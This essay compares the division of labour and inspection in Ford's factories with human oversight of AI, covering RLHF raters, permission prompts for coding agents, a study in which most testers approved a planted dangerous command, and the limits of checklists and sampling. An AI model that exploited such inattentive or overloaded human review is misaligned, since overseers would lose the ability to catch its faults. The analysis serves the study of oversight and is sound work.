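# Task division in Ford's factories and the risk that human oversight of AI becomes routine checking

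## How Ford divided assembly work, and the argument from it to AI review

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people rate, approve, correct or stop what an AI system produces or does. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the safeguard on which every legal regime relies. The paper also warns that when a person must approve each decision, approval becomes rubber-stamping once there are enough decisions. One argument for that prediction compares AI review with work in Henry Ford's car factories, which split skilled assembly into simple tasks that almost anyone could learn and had separate inspectors check the results. The comparison rests on an older idea, the division of labour, which three writers developed between 1776 and the 1910s.

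### The division of labour

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a pin factory where ten men who divided the steps between them made about 48,000 pins a day, while a man working alone might not have made twenty. Smith attributed the gain to practice, the time workers save by not changing tasks, and the machines that specialised work leads people to invent.

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early calculating engines, thought Smith had missed the main cause. In *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he pointed out that a person who does a whole job must have enough skill for its hardest step, and that the employer pays for that skill even during the easier steps. An employer who divides the job can pay for only the skill each step needs.

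Suppose a chair takes ten hours to make. Two hours go on cutting joints, which only a joiner at $30 an hour can do, and eight on sanding and varnishing, which anyone can do at $10 an hour. A joiner who makes the whole chair costs $300. A joiner for two hours and a labourer for eight cost $60 plus $80, or $140. Nobody has worked any faster; the whole saving is in wages. Babbage's real case was English pin-making, in which ten people earned between 4½ pence and 6 shillings a day. Their labour on a pound of pins cost about 13 pence. At the rate of the best-paid man, the same hours would have cost 46 pence. (Babbage called this three and three-quarter times as much, though his figures give about 3.6.)

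Babbage thought the principle held for mental work too, and his example was a set of mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony produced for the French government after the Revolution. Five or six eminent mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight competent ones turned them into numbers, and sixty to eighty other people only added and subtracted. Nine in ten of these calculators knew no further arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. Prony could use unskilled calculators because the competent mathematicians could check the results for errors without repeating the work.

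The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor added a rule about who decides how work is done. Taylor (1903) wanted machine shops to have a planning department that laid out all the work at least a day ahead and gave each man detailed written orders. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, first published in 1911, Taylor (1919) gave management all the planning that workmen had done from experience, arguing that planning and execution mostly require different types of people. According to *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), the labour theorist Harry Braverman later treated this separation of planning from execution as the main mechanism of deskilling, a fall in the skill that a job requires. Taylor's rule goes beyond Babbage's because it makes a reviewer not only cheap to employ but also unable to decide what counts as a fault.

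### The flywheel magneto line

Ford's first moving assembly line, at the Highland Park plant in Michigan, made the flywheel magneto, the generator that powered the Model T's ignition. The line was crude. In April 1913, as The Henry Ford's *Magneto Assembly at the Ford Highland Park Plant, 1913* describes it, each worker fitted a few parts to a flywheel and shoved it along to the next. Ford and Crowther, in *My Life and Work* (1922), gave the times:

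| Arrangement | Time per magneto | Saving on the previous arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| One worker does the whole job | about 20 min | |
| 29 separate operations | 13 min 10 s | 6 min 50 s |
| Line raised by eight inches (1914) | 7 min | 6 min 10 s |
| Speed of the line adjusted | 5 min | 2 min |

Division therefore accounts for less than half of the fifteen minutes saved. Raising the line, which suited Ford's rule that no man should ever have to stoop, saved almost as much as splitting the job into 29 parts. The managers found that sixty inches a minute was too fast for the line and eighteen too slow, and settled on forty-four. Even the first saving doesn't show the effect of division alone, because the workers also began passing the flywheels along a line when they began to specialise.

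The starting figure of twenty minutes also conflicts with the daily output Ford and Crowther reported. They wrote that one man turned out 35 to 40 magnetos in a nine-hour day, which works out at between 13½ and 15½ minutes each. On that count, the split saved between twenty seconds and two and a quarter minutes, and nearly all the gain came later. They do not resolve the discrepancy.

The times make sense only as labour per magneto. The Henry Ford's *Ford Methods and the Ford Shops* (2021) takes the thirteen minutes as the interval between one finished flywheel and the next. But with a worker at each of the 29 operations, that would mean more than six hours of labour per flywheel, far more than one man needed working alone. If the thirteen minutes are labour time, the line finished a flywheel about every 27 seconds.

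Womack (2013), in *Book Value*, lists several other changes that prepared Ford's factories for the powered line of 1914, including standard work cycles, frequent small deliveries of parts to the line, and interchangeable parts. Assemblers had previously filed parts until they fitted. Ford made parts interchangeable by using go/no-go gauges, which show whether a part is within its limits without the inspector having to measure or judge.

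None of these times measures Babbage's effect, which concerns wages and skill. Ford and Crowther wrote that most of the men arrived unskilled and learned their jobs within a few hours or days, and they counted "the reduction of the necessity for thought" among the results of the method. But they denied that Ford had taken skill out of the work, and said it had moved into planning, management and toolmaking.

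### Three kinds of oversight, and what counts as rubber-stamping

People oversee AI at three different points, and a missed fault does different harm at each.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters score or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the answers the raters prefer. *AGISF Week 4*, an introduction to the subject, explains that the labels and feedback have to reflect the values and goals of the people who give them. If a rater prefers a wrong answer, the model learns to produce more like it.

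An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for instance by running commands on a computer, and a person may have to approve its actions as it works. Approving the wrong action can do immediate damage, such as deleting a database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's programming agent by default asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Since August 2026, an automatic check has replaced most of these prompts in new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans.

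People also review finished work, such as a translation, a report or a piece of software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Nuro leaves research agents running overnight, and they have completed code changes ready for review by morning. The unit of review, the amount of work a person judges in one decision, is then a night's output, whereas a permission prompt covers a single command. Any fault the reviewer misses reaches whoever uses the work.

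Rubber-stamping can happen at any of these points. A reviewer rubber-stamps when their approval does not depend on the item under review, so faulty items are as likely to pass as sound ones. The reviewer's hit rate (the share of faulty items they reject) then equals their false alarm rate (the share of sound items they reject).

The approval rate, which is the figure that organisations can most easily collect, does not reveal whether they are equal. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the hit rate is *H* and the false alarm rate is *F*, then

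approval rate = 1 − *pH* − (1 − *p*)*F*.

When faults are rare, *p* is close to zero and *H* has almost no effect on the approval rate. If ten of 1,000 items are faulty, a careful reviewer might reject nine of them, along with 21 sound items, and so approve 97%. A careless reviewer who rejects 30 items at random also approves 97%, but catches less than one fault on average.

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. The company took this as a sign that many were clicking by reflex, though it granted that most of the commands were probably safe. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently did not approve everything. Anthropic could not tell from approval rates alone how often people would catch a dangerous command, so it ran a study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only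 143 testers refused it, a poor hit rate of 13.6%. That is still higher than the 3% of prompts that ordinary users reject, which suggests that the content of the command made some difference. But the two figures come from different groups, and the testers were not working on their own code. Anthropic also published the figures in support of replacing the prompts with its automatic check.

A low approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers examined the submissions either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes what happens when an institution receives more submissions than its reviewers can handle. Approvals continue at the old pace, but reviewers pass or reject some submissions in batches and judge others by the applicant's reputation or affiliation. A reviewer who goes by reputation may reject many submissions without examining any of them.

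### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument from Ford's factories to AI review has four premises:

1. Dividing work lowers the skill that each job needs.
2. Divided work brings with it a separate job of checking, and managers simplify that job in turn.
3. People who make simple, repeated checks of mostly sound items miss the rare fault.
4. Organisations are dividing the review of AI in this way.

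Therefore, AI review will become rubber-stamping.

Rajpal's *From Producing to Validating* (2026) comes close to making this case for freelance workers. Clients who once paid for original writing now generate a draft with AI and pay a freelancer less to correct it. The market treats correction as work almost anyone can do. Rajpal draws on interviews from an ongoing study and on the earlier case of translators whose work shifted from translating to repairing machine translations for lower pay.

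Yet Rajpal also holds that catching an error in fluent text takes real skill, sometimes more than writing the text would have. This is an important difference from Ford's magneto line, where each job needed little skill. The correction jobs are only paid as if they needed little. Babbage's principle assumes that the employer knows how much skill each step requires. A client who underestimates the skill needed will hire someone with too little, and errors will get through even though nobody has simplified the check.

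The premises, if true, also show only that review will get worse, not that it will become rubber-stamping. Rubber-stamping would require the hit rate to fall to the false alarm rate. A reviewer whose hit rate falls from 90% to 40%, with a false alarm rate of 2%, has become much worse at the job but is still telling faulty items from sound ones.

The conclusion could equally be true for reasons unrelated to Ford. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* and *Flow-by-Flow* both attribute the problem to reviewers' workload, and too many cases will overwhelm a skilled person with an undivided job as surely as an unskilled one. Green (2022) examined 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms and concluded, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), that people largely cannot do the oversight required and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems.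 The cause matters because the remedies differ. More reviewers would relieve an overload, but would not help if the job is too simple to hold anyone's attention.

The argument also assumes, without stating it, that someone can check an AI output the way an inspector checks a part. Ford's engineers could fix the test for a part in advance, and applying a gauge cost far less than making the part. Babbage knew that many goods are harder to check. He wrote that a buyer can judge loaf sugar almost at a glance, but that adulterated tea can deceive even a practised eye. The British government could normally buy goods for less than it could make them, but it built its own flour mills because that cost less than verifying every sack it bought.

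Some AI outputs resemble the sugar. A program that must sort a list, for example, either sorts it or does not. Others are closer to the tea. Some faults do not show in any single output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of a system that scores job interviews and may mark down applicants whose first language is not English. An overseer can find that fault only by comparing the scores of many applicants. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike expects the problem to grow, because AI systems take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same.

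Ford's inspectors are a poor comparison for people reviewing an output that has no such test, because those reviewers cannot check it with a simple measurement. An organisation can still give them a short checklist, and they may then miss every fault it does not cover, even if they apply each item with full attention.

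## Does dividing work into small tasks remove skill?

Dividing work can reduce the skill a job requires, the skill a worker has or the skill of a whole workforce, and any one of these can fall without the others. Suppose ten joiners each make whole chairs, until their employer keeps two of them to cut the joints and hires eight labourers to sand and varnish. Eight of the ten jobs now need little skill. The labourers have lost no skill, and one who used to dig ditches may have gained some. The two remaining joiners may lose skill as they slowly forget how to varnish. The effect on the workforce depends on where the other eight joiners go. If the cheaper chairs sell five times as well, the employer needs all ten joiners again, alongside forty labourers. The trade then has as many skilled people as before, but they make up only a fifth of its workers.

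The argument from Ford's factories to AI review starts from the premise that dividing work lowers the skill each job needs. This is slightly too strong even for chairmaking. Division makes most of the jobs easier, but someone still has to do the hardest step, cutting the joints, which is as hard as it ever was.

### Training times at Ford

Ford and Crowther gave the time a man needed to become proficient in the jobs at the factory:

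| Training needed | Share of jobs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| One day or less | 43% | 43% |
| One day to one week | 36% | 79% |
| One to two weeks | 6% | 85% |
| One month to one year | 14% | 99% |
| One to six years | 1% | 100% |

The last 1% included toolmaking and die sinking (cutting the steel dies that press metal into shape). Nearly four jobs in five took a week or less to learn. The figures seem to count kinds of job rather than workers, so the share of workers in these quickly learned jobs could be higher or lower. Ford and Crowther give no comparable figures for the company's early years, so the table doesn't show how much simpler the jobs had become. Men also went on learning after they became proficient. A man might do acceptable work within two or three days but could do more after a year.

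The foundry provides something closer to a comparison over time. In 1910 it cast the first Model T cylinders by hand and employed both skilled moulders and unskilled labourers. By 1922 about 5% of the men were thoroughly skilled, and the rest each did one operation that "the most stupid man can learn within two days". Ford and Crowther don't say how many of the men were moulders in 1910, so we don't know how far the skilled share fell. Machines had also taken over the moulding, so the division of work was not the only cause.

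Their clearest case of a job losing its skill involves hardly any division of the physical work. A tool hardener used to judge from experience how hot the steel was. The company then began to measure the heat with a pyrometer, an instrument for high temperatures. The man at the furnace did not see the reading and had no say over the heat; he followed signals from coloured electric lights. The steel probably came out better, since the old method was unreliable, but a man who saw only the lights had little chance of noticing when they were wrong.

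This case fits Ford's claim that skill had moved into planning, management and toolmaking. Someone had to know the right temperature for the steel and set up the lights. The company's skilled men were its toolmakers, pattern makers, machinists and experimental workmen, who made it easy for others to build cars.

Some skilled men also held unskilled jobs. The company kept cards recording the trades men had practised before they joined, and when Ford once wanted a Swiss watchmaker, he found one running a drill press. The job used none of the man's watchmaking skill, but he still had it, at least for a while.

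### Braverman's thesis

The best-known account of such changes as a general trend is *Labor and Monopoly Capital* by Braverman (1974), a former coppersmith. He took three principles from Taylor: managers collect workers' accumulated knowledge and reduce it to rules, move planning out of the workshop, and then use their monopoly of that knowledge to control each step of the work.

A job can lose its skill without anyone splitting the physical task, if someone else takes over the decisions. Taylor's study of metal cutting is an example. A machinist at a lathe had to choose the shape of the tool, the speed, the depth of the cut and much else, and Taylor worked with twelve such variables. Over 26 years from 1880, he ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests and cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He turned the results into a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step. One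 machinist still did the whole cut, as one man still tended Ford's furnace, but he had to follow instructions based on the slide rule instead of his own judgement.

Braverman thought that employers wanted cheap labour as well as control. He quoted Taylor's remark that the system would not reach its full possibilities until "men who are of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines. He also quoted an editorial from the ironmoulders' union journal, which argued that craftsmanship depended less on dexterity than on the knowledge "to understand and overcome the constantly arising difficulties" when tools, materials or conditions varied. If the moulders were right, a worker who has only instructions can handle routine work but will struggle when something unusual happens.

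Ford and Braverman both thought that skill had moved from the shop floor to planners and engineers. Ford called this a gain because unskilled men enjoyed the results, while Braverman called it a loss because most workers understood less and less of the process they were part of.

### Hand and machine labour in the 1890s

Neither man measured skill before and after a change. The US Department of Labor came close in the 1890s, when its agents recorded, operation by operation, how people made several hundred products by old hand methods and in modern factories. In *De-skilling* (2024), Atack, Margo and Rhode matched 4,398 operations across the two methods and classed the workers by job title. On average, craftsmen and other skilled workers supplied 44% of the time spent on an operation under hand methods and 13% in the factories. In about 36% of the operations, less skilled workers did a larger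 share of the work in the factories, and usually they did all of it.

Machinery alone might explain this, since the factories used power, mostly steam, in 55% of the operations. Simply comparing powered and unpowered operations could mislead, because owners chose which ones to power. Atack and colleagues therefore had a team member who knew the history of technology sort the words describing the tasks by whether machines of the period could do them, without looking at the data. Machines could do "cutting" and "sewing", for example, but not "overseeing" or "finishing". They used this sorting to predict which operations had power, so that the estimate would reflect what was technically possible rather than what owners preferred. They estimated that power made deskilling about 10 percentage points more likely. Since 55% of operations used power, it accounts for 5.6 of the 36 points, or 16% of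 the deskilling.

Division of labour accounts for more of the deskilling than machinery does. The average worker performed 49% of the operations that went into a product under hand methods, and 9% in the factories. When Atack and colleagues added this change and other differences to their model, the change in division accounted for about 45% of the deskilling and machinery for 8%. They do not claim that division caused the deskilling, because they had no equivalent of the word test for division. But even in operations without power, the craftsmen's share of the time fell from 42% to about 18%, so machinery cannot explain all of the deskilling.

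The figures probably overstate the change in manufacturing generally. The agents looked for the most advanced factories and the most old-fashioned workshops, and for about three-quarters of the hand-made products they had to find people who remembered the old methods.

The figures also measure skill by who did an operation rather than by how much skill it needed. A shoemaker working alone counts as skilled even during the easiest step. If a factory gives that step to an operative, the data show deskilling, although the step is as hard as before. This is Babbage's effect, in which the employer stops paying a craftsman to do easy work. It is enough to support the premise about jobs, because the operative's job no longer includes the hard steps. But the data cannot be used to test Ford's claim that skill moved into planning, because the agents were documenting production and recorded almost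 no office staff.

### Did the whole workforce lose skill?

Taylor thought workers would rise as jobs became simpler. A labourer could move up by taking over part of a machinist's work, and the machinist could become a foreman. Braverman accepted that this happened in growing industries, but he thought it hid a longer decline in skill. Each new group of workers, often from farms, entered jobs that had already lost their skill, and these workers had nothing to compare the jobs with.

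The historical figures support parts of both views. Katz and Margo found that the share of skilled manual workers in American manufacturing fell by 17 percentage points between 1850 and 1910, while the share of operatives and labourers rose by only 7 points. The other 10 points presumably went to office staff and managers, which roughly fits Ford's claim. In every decade of the twentieth century except possibly the 1940s, demand for skilled labour grew much faster than demand for unskilled labour.

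English records also show growth at both ends of the skill range. De Pleijt and Weisdorf (2017), in *Human capital formation from occupations*, classified the jobs of more than 30,000 male workers between 1550 and 1850. The unskilled share rose from 20% to nearly 40%, mainly because the share of semi-skilled manual workers fell, while the share of highly skilled workmen rose modestly. Job titles cannot show how much of this change came from dividing work, because much else changed in England over those three centuries.

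Braverman's critics concentrated on the twentieth century. In *The Deskilling Controversy*, Attewell (1987) disputed the claim that capitalism was making the working class ever less skilled, and used the computerisation of clerical work to show weaknesses in the method behind that claim. The sociologist Kenneth Spenner reviewed earlier studies of skill trends and found a modest rise in skill overall. In *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, Adler (1990) accepted that deskilling happens, but thought it was local and short-lived within a long rise in the skill that work requires. Much of that paper is about what Marx meant, which isn't evidence about factories, but Adler thought the data on skill trends made the idea plausible enough to pursue.

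Adler also noted that many automated jobs require a lot of training but are still boring, so a person checking an AI's work could be highly skilled and still lose interest.

Braverman answered the evidence on averages by arguing that average skill can rise even when most workers lose skill, if engineers learn more while machine operators learn less. He compared this to saying that a statistician with one foot in the fire and the other in ice water is comfortable on average.

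Braverman also distrusted the categories in the American census. Manual workers made up about 36% of employed people in both 1900 and 1970, but among them the share of labourers had fallen sharply and the share of machine operatives had risen. The census used the classes of an official, Alba Edwards, which made this look like a move from unskilled to semi-skilled work. Braverman argued that Edwards had counted people as semi-skilled for operating or tending a machine, whatever skill that took. A truck driver therefore counted as semi-skilled and a man who drove a team of horses as unskilled, though Braverman saw no reason to think that driving a truck was harder. Atack and colleagues also use Edwards's categories but avoid this problem by counting operatives and labourers together.

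Defenders of Braverman argue that critics have attacked a cruder thesis than the one he held. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he thought it too simple to say that capitalism steadily pushes workers into more menial jobs. *Defending Marx and Braverman* emphasises that he saw the same changes in much office work, so a move from factories to offices is not in itself a gain in skill. This defence is partly fair, since Braverman conceded that the growth of technical and administrative staff complicated the picture. But he also wrote of "the incessant lowering of the working class as a whole", which is hard to reconcile with the growing demand for skilled labour unless most of the people in the new skilled jobs fall outside the working class, so much of the dispute depends on whether they count as part of it.

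### Turnover and the five-dollar day

In the 1970s, other writers on labour objected that simplifying jobs is only one way to control work. Andrew Friedman described employers who gave skilled workers more discretion in return for loyalty. Richard Edwards pointed to company rules and promotion ladders. Michael Burawoy, who worked as a machine operator in a Chicago factory, saw operators raise their own output by making a game of beating their quotas.

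Ford also needed more than simple jobs, because the men would not stay in them. Braverman, drawing on Keith Sward's history of the company, put turnover at 380% in 1913. Late that year, the company had to hire 963 men to add 100 to its workforce. Ford and Crowther gave nearly the same rate, with about 53,000 hires a year to keep 14,000 men.

In January 1914 Ford cut the working day from nine hours to eight and introduced a minimum of five dollars a day, which doubled the pay of about half the men. The company hired only 6,508 people in 1915, most of them because the business was growing. To qualify for the five dollars, a man needed six months' service, and about fifty investigators checked whether workers kept clean homes, saved money and took care of their families.

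The hiring figures do not show how much of the turnover came from the simplicity of the work. The company had also replaced bonuses with a flat wage of $2.34 a day, and other employers in Detroit paid just as well for less mechanised jobs. The company then changed hours and pay at the same time. Henry Ford maintained that most men preferred work that needed no thought. He gave the example of a man who had dipped gears in oil for eight years and refused every better job, but thousands of others had left at the old wage.

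The turnover also complicates Babbage's calculation. Ford ended up paying unskilled men far more than the going rate, but still called the five-dollar day one of the company's finest cost-cutting moves.

### Who holds the skill that the checker lacks

Employers can therefore make most jobs simpler by dividing the work, while concentrating the skill elsewhere. This means a simple job checking AI output is not dangerous in itself. Ford's furnace hand could safely follow the coloured lights as long as someone in the company knew the right temperature and the pyrometer measured it correctly. Similarly, a reviewer who follows a checklist depends on whether the person who wrote it could have recognised a bad output without it.

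Ford moved the furnace hand's judgement to an engineer, but some review work may have no equivalent of that engineer. Clients who pay freelancers to correct AI drafts, for example, may not know enough about the subject to write instructions for the check. If the freelancer also knows too little, nobody has the judgement the check needs.

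## How inspection became a separate and simplified job

Of the workers in a car factory, the inspector most resembles a reviewer of AI outputs, because an inspector decides whether something that someone else has made is good enough. According to the argument from Ford's factories, dividing work creates the inspector's job, and managers then simplify it as they simplified the others.

### The piston-and-rod bench

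Ford and Crowther describe a job that was divided among workers and given an inspector at the same time. At first, twenty-eight men at two benches fitted pistons to connecting rods. Each man did the whole job, which took about three minutes. He pushed the pin out of the piston, oiled it, slipped the rod into place, put the pin through both, tightened one screw and opened another. Nobody inspected the results, and the motor line returned many assemblies as defective.

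A foreman with a stopwatch found that the men spent four hours of their nine-hour day walking as they gathered materials and pushed away finished pieces. He split the job into three, put three men on each side of a bench with a slide on it, and placed an inspector at the end. The squad shrank from 28 men to 14. Later, seven men turned out 2,600 assemblies in eight hours.

Ford and Crowther make the gain look much bigger than it was. They give the old output as 175 assemblies a day for all 28 men, which would mean that output per man-hour rose about 67-fold. But 175 assemblies in nine hours is one every three minutes and five seconds, the time they give for one man to do one. The 175 must therefore be each man's output. On that reading, the labour in an assembly fell from 185 seconds to 78, so each man produced 2.4 times as much per hour. Most of the time saved came from ending the walking,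 which alone would have cut the labour to 103 seconds.

If the seven men were six assemblers and an inspector, as the layout suggests, the inspector had about eleven seconds for each assembly. That may have been enough to check a pin and two screws. Ford and Crowther don't say what he looked for or how many defective assemblies still reached the motor line.

The bench example is weak evidence that dividing work creates a need for checking, because the defects appeared while each man was still doing the whole job. The foreman could also have added an inspector without dividing the job. Division probably made inspection easier to arrange, since all the work now passed one man at the end of the bench.

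Ford did not always make checking a separate job. According to Assembly Magazine, three men at station 35 of the Model T chassis line recorded chassis and car numbers and also acted as inspectors. Ford and Crowther wrote that each workman was "absolutely responsible for his work". They also wrote that the head of the factory had about half a dozen assistants without fixed duties, one of whom had "grabbed inspection".

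### Inspection departments

Factories employed full-time inspectors before Ford. *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States*, by the quality specialist Joseph Juran (1995), begins with the master craftsman, who inspected his shop's goods before he sold them. The early factories split the trades into specialised tasks, and their large departments employed full-time inspectors who reported to the production supervisor. American factories then adopted Taylor's system, which Juran thought harmed quality by emphasising productivity. To restore the balance, managers moved the inspectors into central departments under a chief inspector, despite bitter opposition from the production supervisors.

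An inspector in a central department no longer worked for the person who wanted the parts to pass. But with inspection separate, when a defective product reached a customer, senior managers commonly asked the chief inspector, "Why did you let this get out?" They were less likely to ask the production manager why he had made it that way. In time, many people came to believe that quality was the inspection department's responsibility.

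Juran's example is the Hawthorne Works, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System. Its production departments had to meet schedules, achieve high productivity and keep up piecework earnings, and they left quality to the inspectors. At its largest, in about 1928, Hawthorne had over 40,000 employees, and 5,200 of them, about one in eight, worked in its quality department. Checking was therefore a large expense even where managers had simplified it.

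Juran offers no defect rates from before and after Taylor, so his claim that Taylor's system damaged quality rests on his judgement. The American Society for Quality's *The History of Quality* gives much the same account, but adds that Taylor's approach used craftsmen as inspectors. If so, some early inspectors were highly skilled, and making inspection a separate job did not in itself simplify it.

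*Inspection Methods* (1925), a paper on the Buick company's practice, ties inspection to unskilled labour more directly. Apprenticeship had declined, and unskilled men on piecework now assembled the cars, so the parts had to fit accurately when they arrived. Careful inspection let the company use cheaper labour in assembly. Inspection was therefore partly a cause of the division of work as well as a result of it.

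Buick's officials thought that a plant had no excuse for poor accuracy if it had at least one inspector for every 15 production workers. They budgeted an hour of inspection for about every 10 hours of production in the engine plant and about every 34 in the iron foundry. They set each ratio by the nature of the work, so they may have thought castings needed less checking, which would explain why the foundry's budget fell well short of their own standard. In practice, the plants usually had fewer hours of production per hour of inspection than budgeted, which suggests that they needed more inspection than the budget allowed.

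The courts gave carmakers a reason to inspect that was unrelated to the division of work. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held the company liable for an injury caused by a defective wheel, which Buick had bought from another manufacturer. According to Clarke's *Final Inspection of 1939 Chevrolets, Flint, Michigan*, the message to carmakers was that their best defence in a lawsuit was evidence of tests and inspections. A company with this motive needs proof that it inspected its cars, and it can have that proof even if its inspectors find very few defects.

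Large inspection departments did not last everywhere. Japanese manufacturers, including Toyota, relied less on inspecting finished products and more on improving the process that made them. In *Inspection*, a paper from Chevrolet, Goble (1983) called inspection the car industry's "endangered species".

### The go/no-go gauge

The go/no-go gauge was the main tool that simplified the inspector's job. Suppose a shaft should be one inch thick, and the engineers will accept anything from 0.999 to 1.001 inches. A toolmaker cuts two gaps in a piece of steel, one 1.001 inches wide and the other 0.999. A good shaft fits into the wider gap, called "go", but not into the narrower one, called "no-go". Without knowing what the shaft is for, the inspector can tell that it is too thick if it won't enter the first gap and too thin if it enters the second.

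In *Methods of Machine Shop Work*, a textbook for apprentices and students, Halsey (1914) explains why a stiff gauge helped unskilled people so much. Machinists traditionally compared sizes with calipers, whose flexible legs spring apart slightly as they pass over a part, so the user has to judge the size from a faint change in pressure. Given two steel plugs of slightly different size, a toolmaker with calipers could detect the difference with reasonable certainty, but an unskilled person could not detect it at all. With a stiff gauge, anyone could feel that the larger plug took more effort.

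Simplifying the check therefore made unskilled inspectors better at it. This is a serious problem for the argument, drawn from Ford's factories, that a simpler check is a step towards rubber-stamping. When an inspector uses a gauge properly, the verdict depends almost entirely on the part. He may still stop paying attention, but that is a different failure from being unable to tell a good part from a bad one.

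But the inspector lost all discretion. Halsey warned that letting a workman judge how closely the work should match the gauge would "practically abandon the system". An inspector with only a gauge cannot tell whether the engineers have set the wrong limits, and a gauge for thickness will not reveal a crack.

Halsey also thought that calipers would always be better for much of the work of making parts. They pass over a shaft that is still too thick, and a skilled machinist can feel how much metal has yet to come off. A stiff gauge does not go on until the shaft is nearly the right size, so it "gives no warning" that the next cut may be too deep. This makes it better for checking finished parts than for guiding the work.

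The skill that the inspector no longer needed had moved to the engineers who set the limits and the toolmakers who made the gauges. Someone also had to check the gauges, because parts rub against the "go" end and widen its gap. The gauge then lets through shafts that are too thick, and an inspector who follows the rules will pass them. Halsey recommended one set of gauges for the workmen, another for the inspectors, and a third only for checking the other two.

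Ford's company valued accurate measurement enough to buy a Swedish instrument maker, C. E. Johansson, in 1923. It moved the business and its founder to Dearborn, Michigan, according to The Henry Ford's *Worker Using Johansson Gauges in Machine Shop at Ford Motor Company Plant* (1924). Johansson made steel blocks that toolmakers combined to produce exact lengths for setting other gauges. Britain's National Physical Laboratory examined a set and found a detectable error, of a hundred-thousandth of an inch, in only two blocks.

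### Inspectors under time study, and machines in their place

Some engineers wanted to apply Taylor's methods to the inspectors themselves. Frauenthal (1926), in *Inspection Along the Line*, proposed timing their work and using job analysis to decide how many inspectors each department needed. On the production line, an inspector would have a station with a definite list of checks, timed to match the operations around it. Each inspector would know how much work the company expected of him, and the foreman could quickly check that he had done it.

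Frauenthal also suggested a bonus based on the amount of rejected and scrapped material per car and the number of inspectors employed. If less scrap meant a bigger bonus, inspectors could have earned more by passing doubtful parts. Frauenthal acknowledged that few companies had adopted incentive pay for workers who did not make anything directly. The proposal therefore shows that managers could treat inspection like any other factory job, but not that most did.

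Engineers also disagreed about how simple the check should be. Buick generally preferred go/no-go gauges because they were quick and set definite limits. Frauenthal argued that direct-reading instruments were better than plug gauges. Some of Buick's inspection required a trained eye. Inspectors identified a steel by holding it against a grinding wheel and studying the sparks. They could determine its carbon content and estimate its nickel, chromium, tungsten and vanadium content.

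At the other extreme, a check could become simple enough for a machine to do. *Automatic Machine Gaging* (1928) describes a machine for testing carbon protector blocks, small parts that guarded telephone lines against electrical surges. The machine accepted a block if one dimension was between 0.0024 and 0.0032 inches. It saved $8,000 on 4.5 million blocks a year compared with testing by hand, or less than a fifth of a cent per block.

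Another machine saved only about $1,200 a year, but it replaced a test so monotonous that hardly anyone would do it for long. Here, simplifying inspection ended with a machine replacing the inspector, rather than with a bored inspector passing everything. This was possible because the company could state the test exactly enough to build it into a machine.

### Sampling

Factories could also save on inspection by checking fewer parts. Buick inspected every major part it made but only 10% of the parts it bought from other companies. If any of that 10% were faulty, it checked the rest.

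Suppose a box holds 1,000 parts, ten of them faulty, and an inspector checks 100 at random. Each faulty part has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all ten are left out and the box passes is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With 50 faulty parts, the box would pass less than 1% of the time. With only one, it would pass 90% of the time. Sampling therefore works well for catching bad batches but often misses rare faults, even if the inspector never makes a mistake.

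Sampling a fixed 10% of each box also gives uneven protection. If one part in a hundred is faulty in every box, a box of 100 passes 90% of the time, a box of 1,000 passes 35% of the time, and a box of 10,000 almost never passes. Hawthorne had used sampling widely but without a theory. In 1926 a team from Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed basing it on probability theory, and a joint committee later developed tables for choosing samples.

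The calculation assumes that the inspector picks parts at random. A sample taken only from the top layer of the box may not represent the rest. Inspectors can also use the sample to predict the quality of next week's parts, but only if the manufacturing process stays the same. *Quality Control* (1927), another Bell System paper, calls a product "controlled" when its deviations from the average are no larger than chance can explain. A sample will probably reveal a worn drill, which may spoil hundreds of holes, but will probably miss a single hole spoiled by a moment's carelessness.

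Sampling is also suitable only when the buyer can accept a few faults. During the Second World War, the American armed forces at first inspected almost every unit of equipment they received, because unsafe equipment was unacceptable. This took so many inspectors that the forces had trouble recruiting, training and keeping them. They increasingly used sampling instead, with tables adapted from the Bell System's, accepting a calculated risk in order to need fewer inspectors.

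### When a simple check is enough

An inspector with little skill could do the job well under four conditions:

1. Someone had written down in advance what counted as a fault.
2. The fault was visible in the single part, without comparing it with others or seeing it in use.
3. The test was cheap compared with making the part.
4. Nobody had made the part to deceive the inspector.

These conditions did not always hold, even in car factories. A written specification covers only the faults that its writer thought of. When a part fails in a new way, an inspector needs to understand what the part is for, and the gauge had made that knowledge unnecessary.

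Some differences between cars appear only after assembly. Ford and Crowther wrote that two Fords built from interchangeable parts still had different "road habits". Experienced drivers told them they could pick out a car they had driven for an hour from a group of similar ones, though only by driving it. The inspectors' gauges could not have revealed these differences, which were not necessarily faults. Noise was another difficulty, and *Technique of Sound Measurements* (1926) describes the growing use of instruments to find its causes in car parts.

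The test was cheap only because factories used it so often. Halsey thought that the cost of gauges kept many workshops from using them as much as they should have. A workshop might need three sets for a single dimension, and it had to discard fixed gauges whenever the engineers changed the limits. Ford could spread that cost over as many as 4,000 cars a day. A workshop making ten of an item would do better to employ a skilled man with an adjustable instrument.

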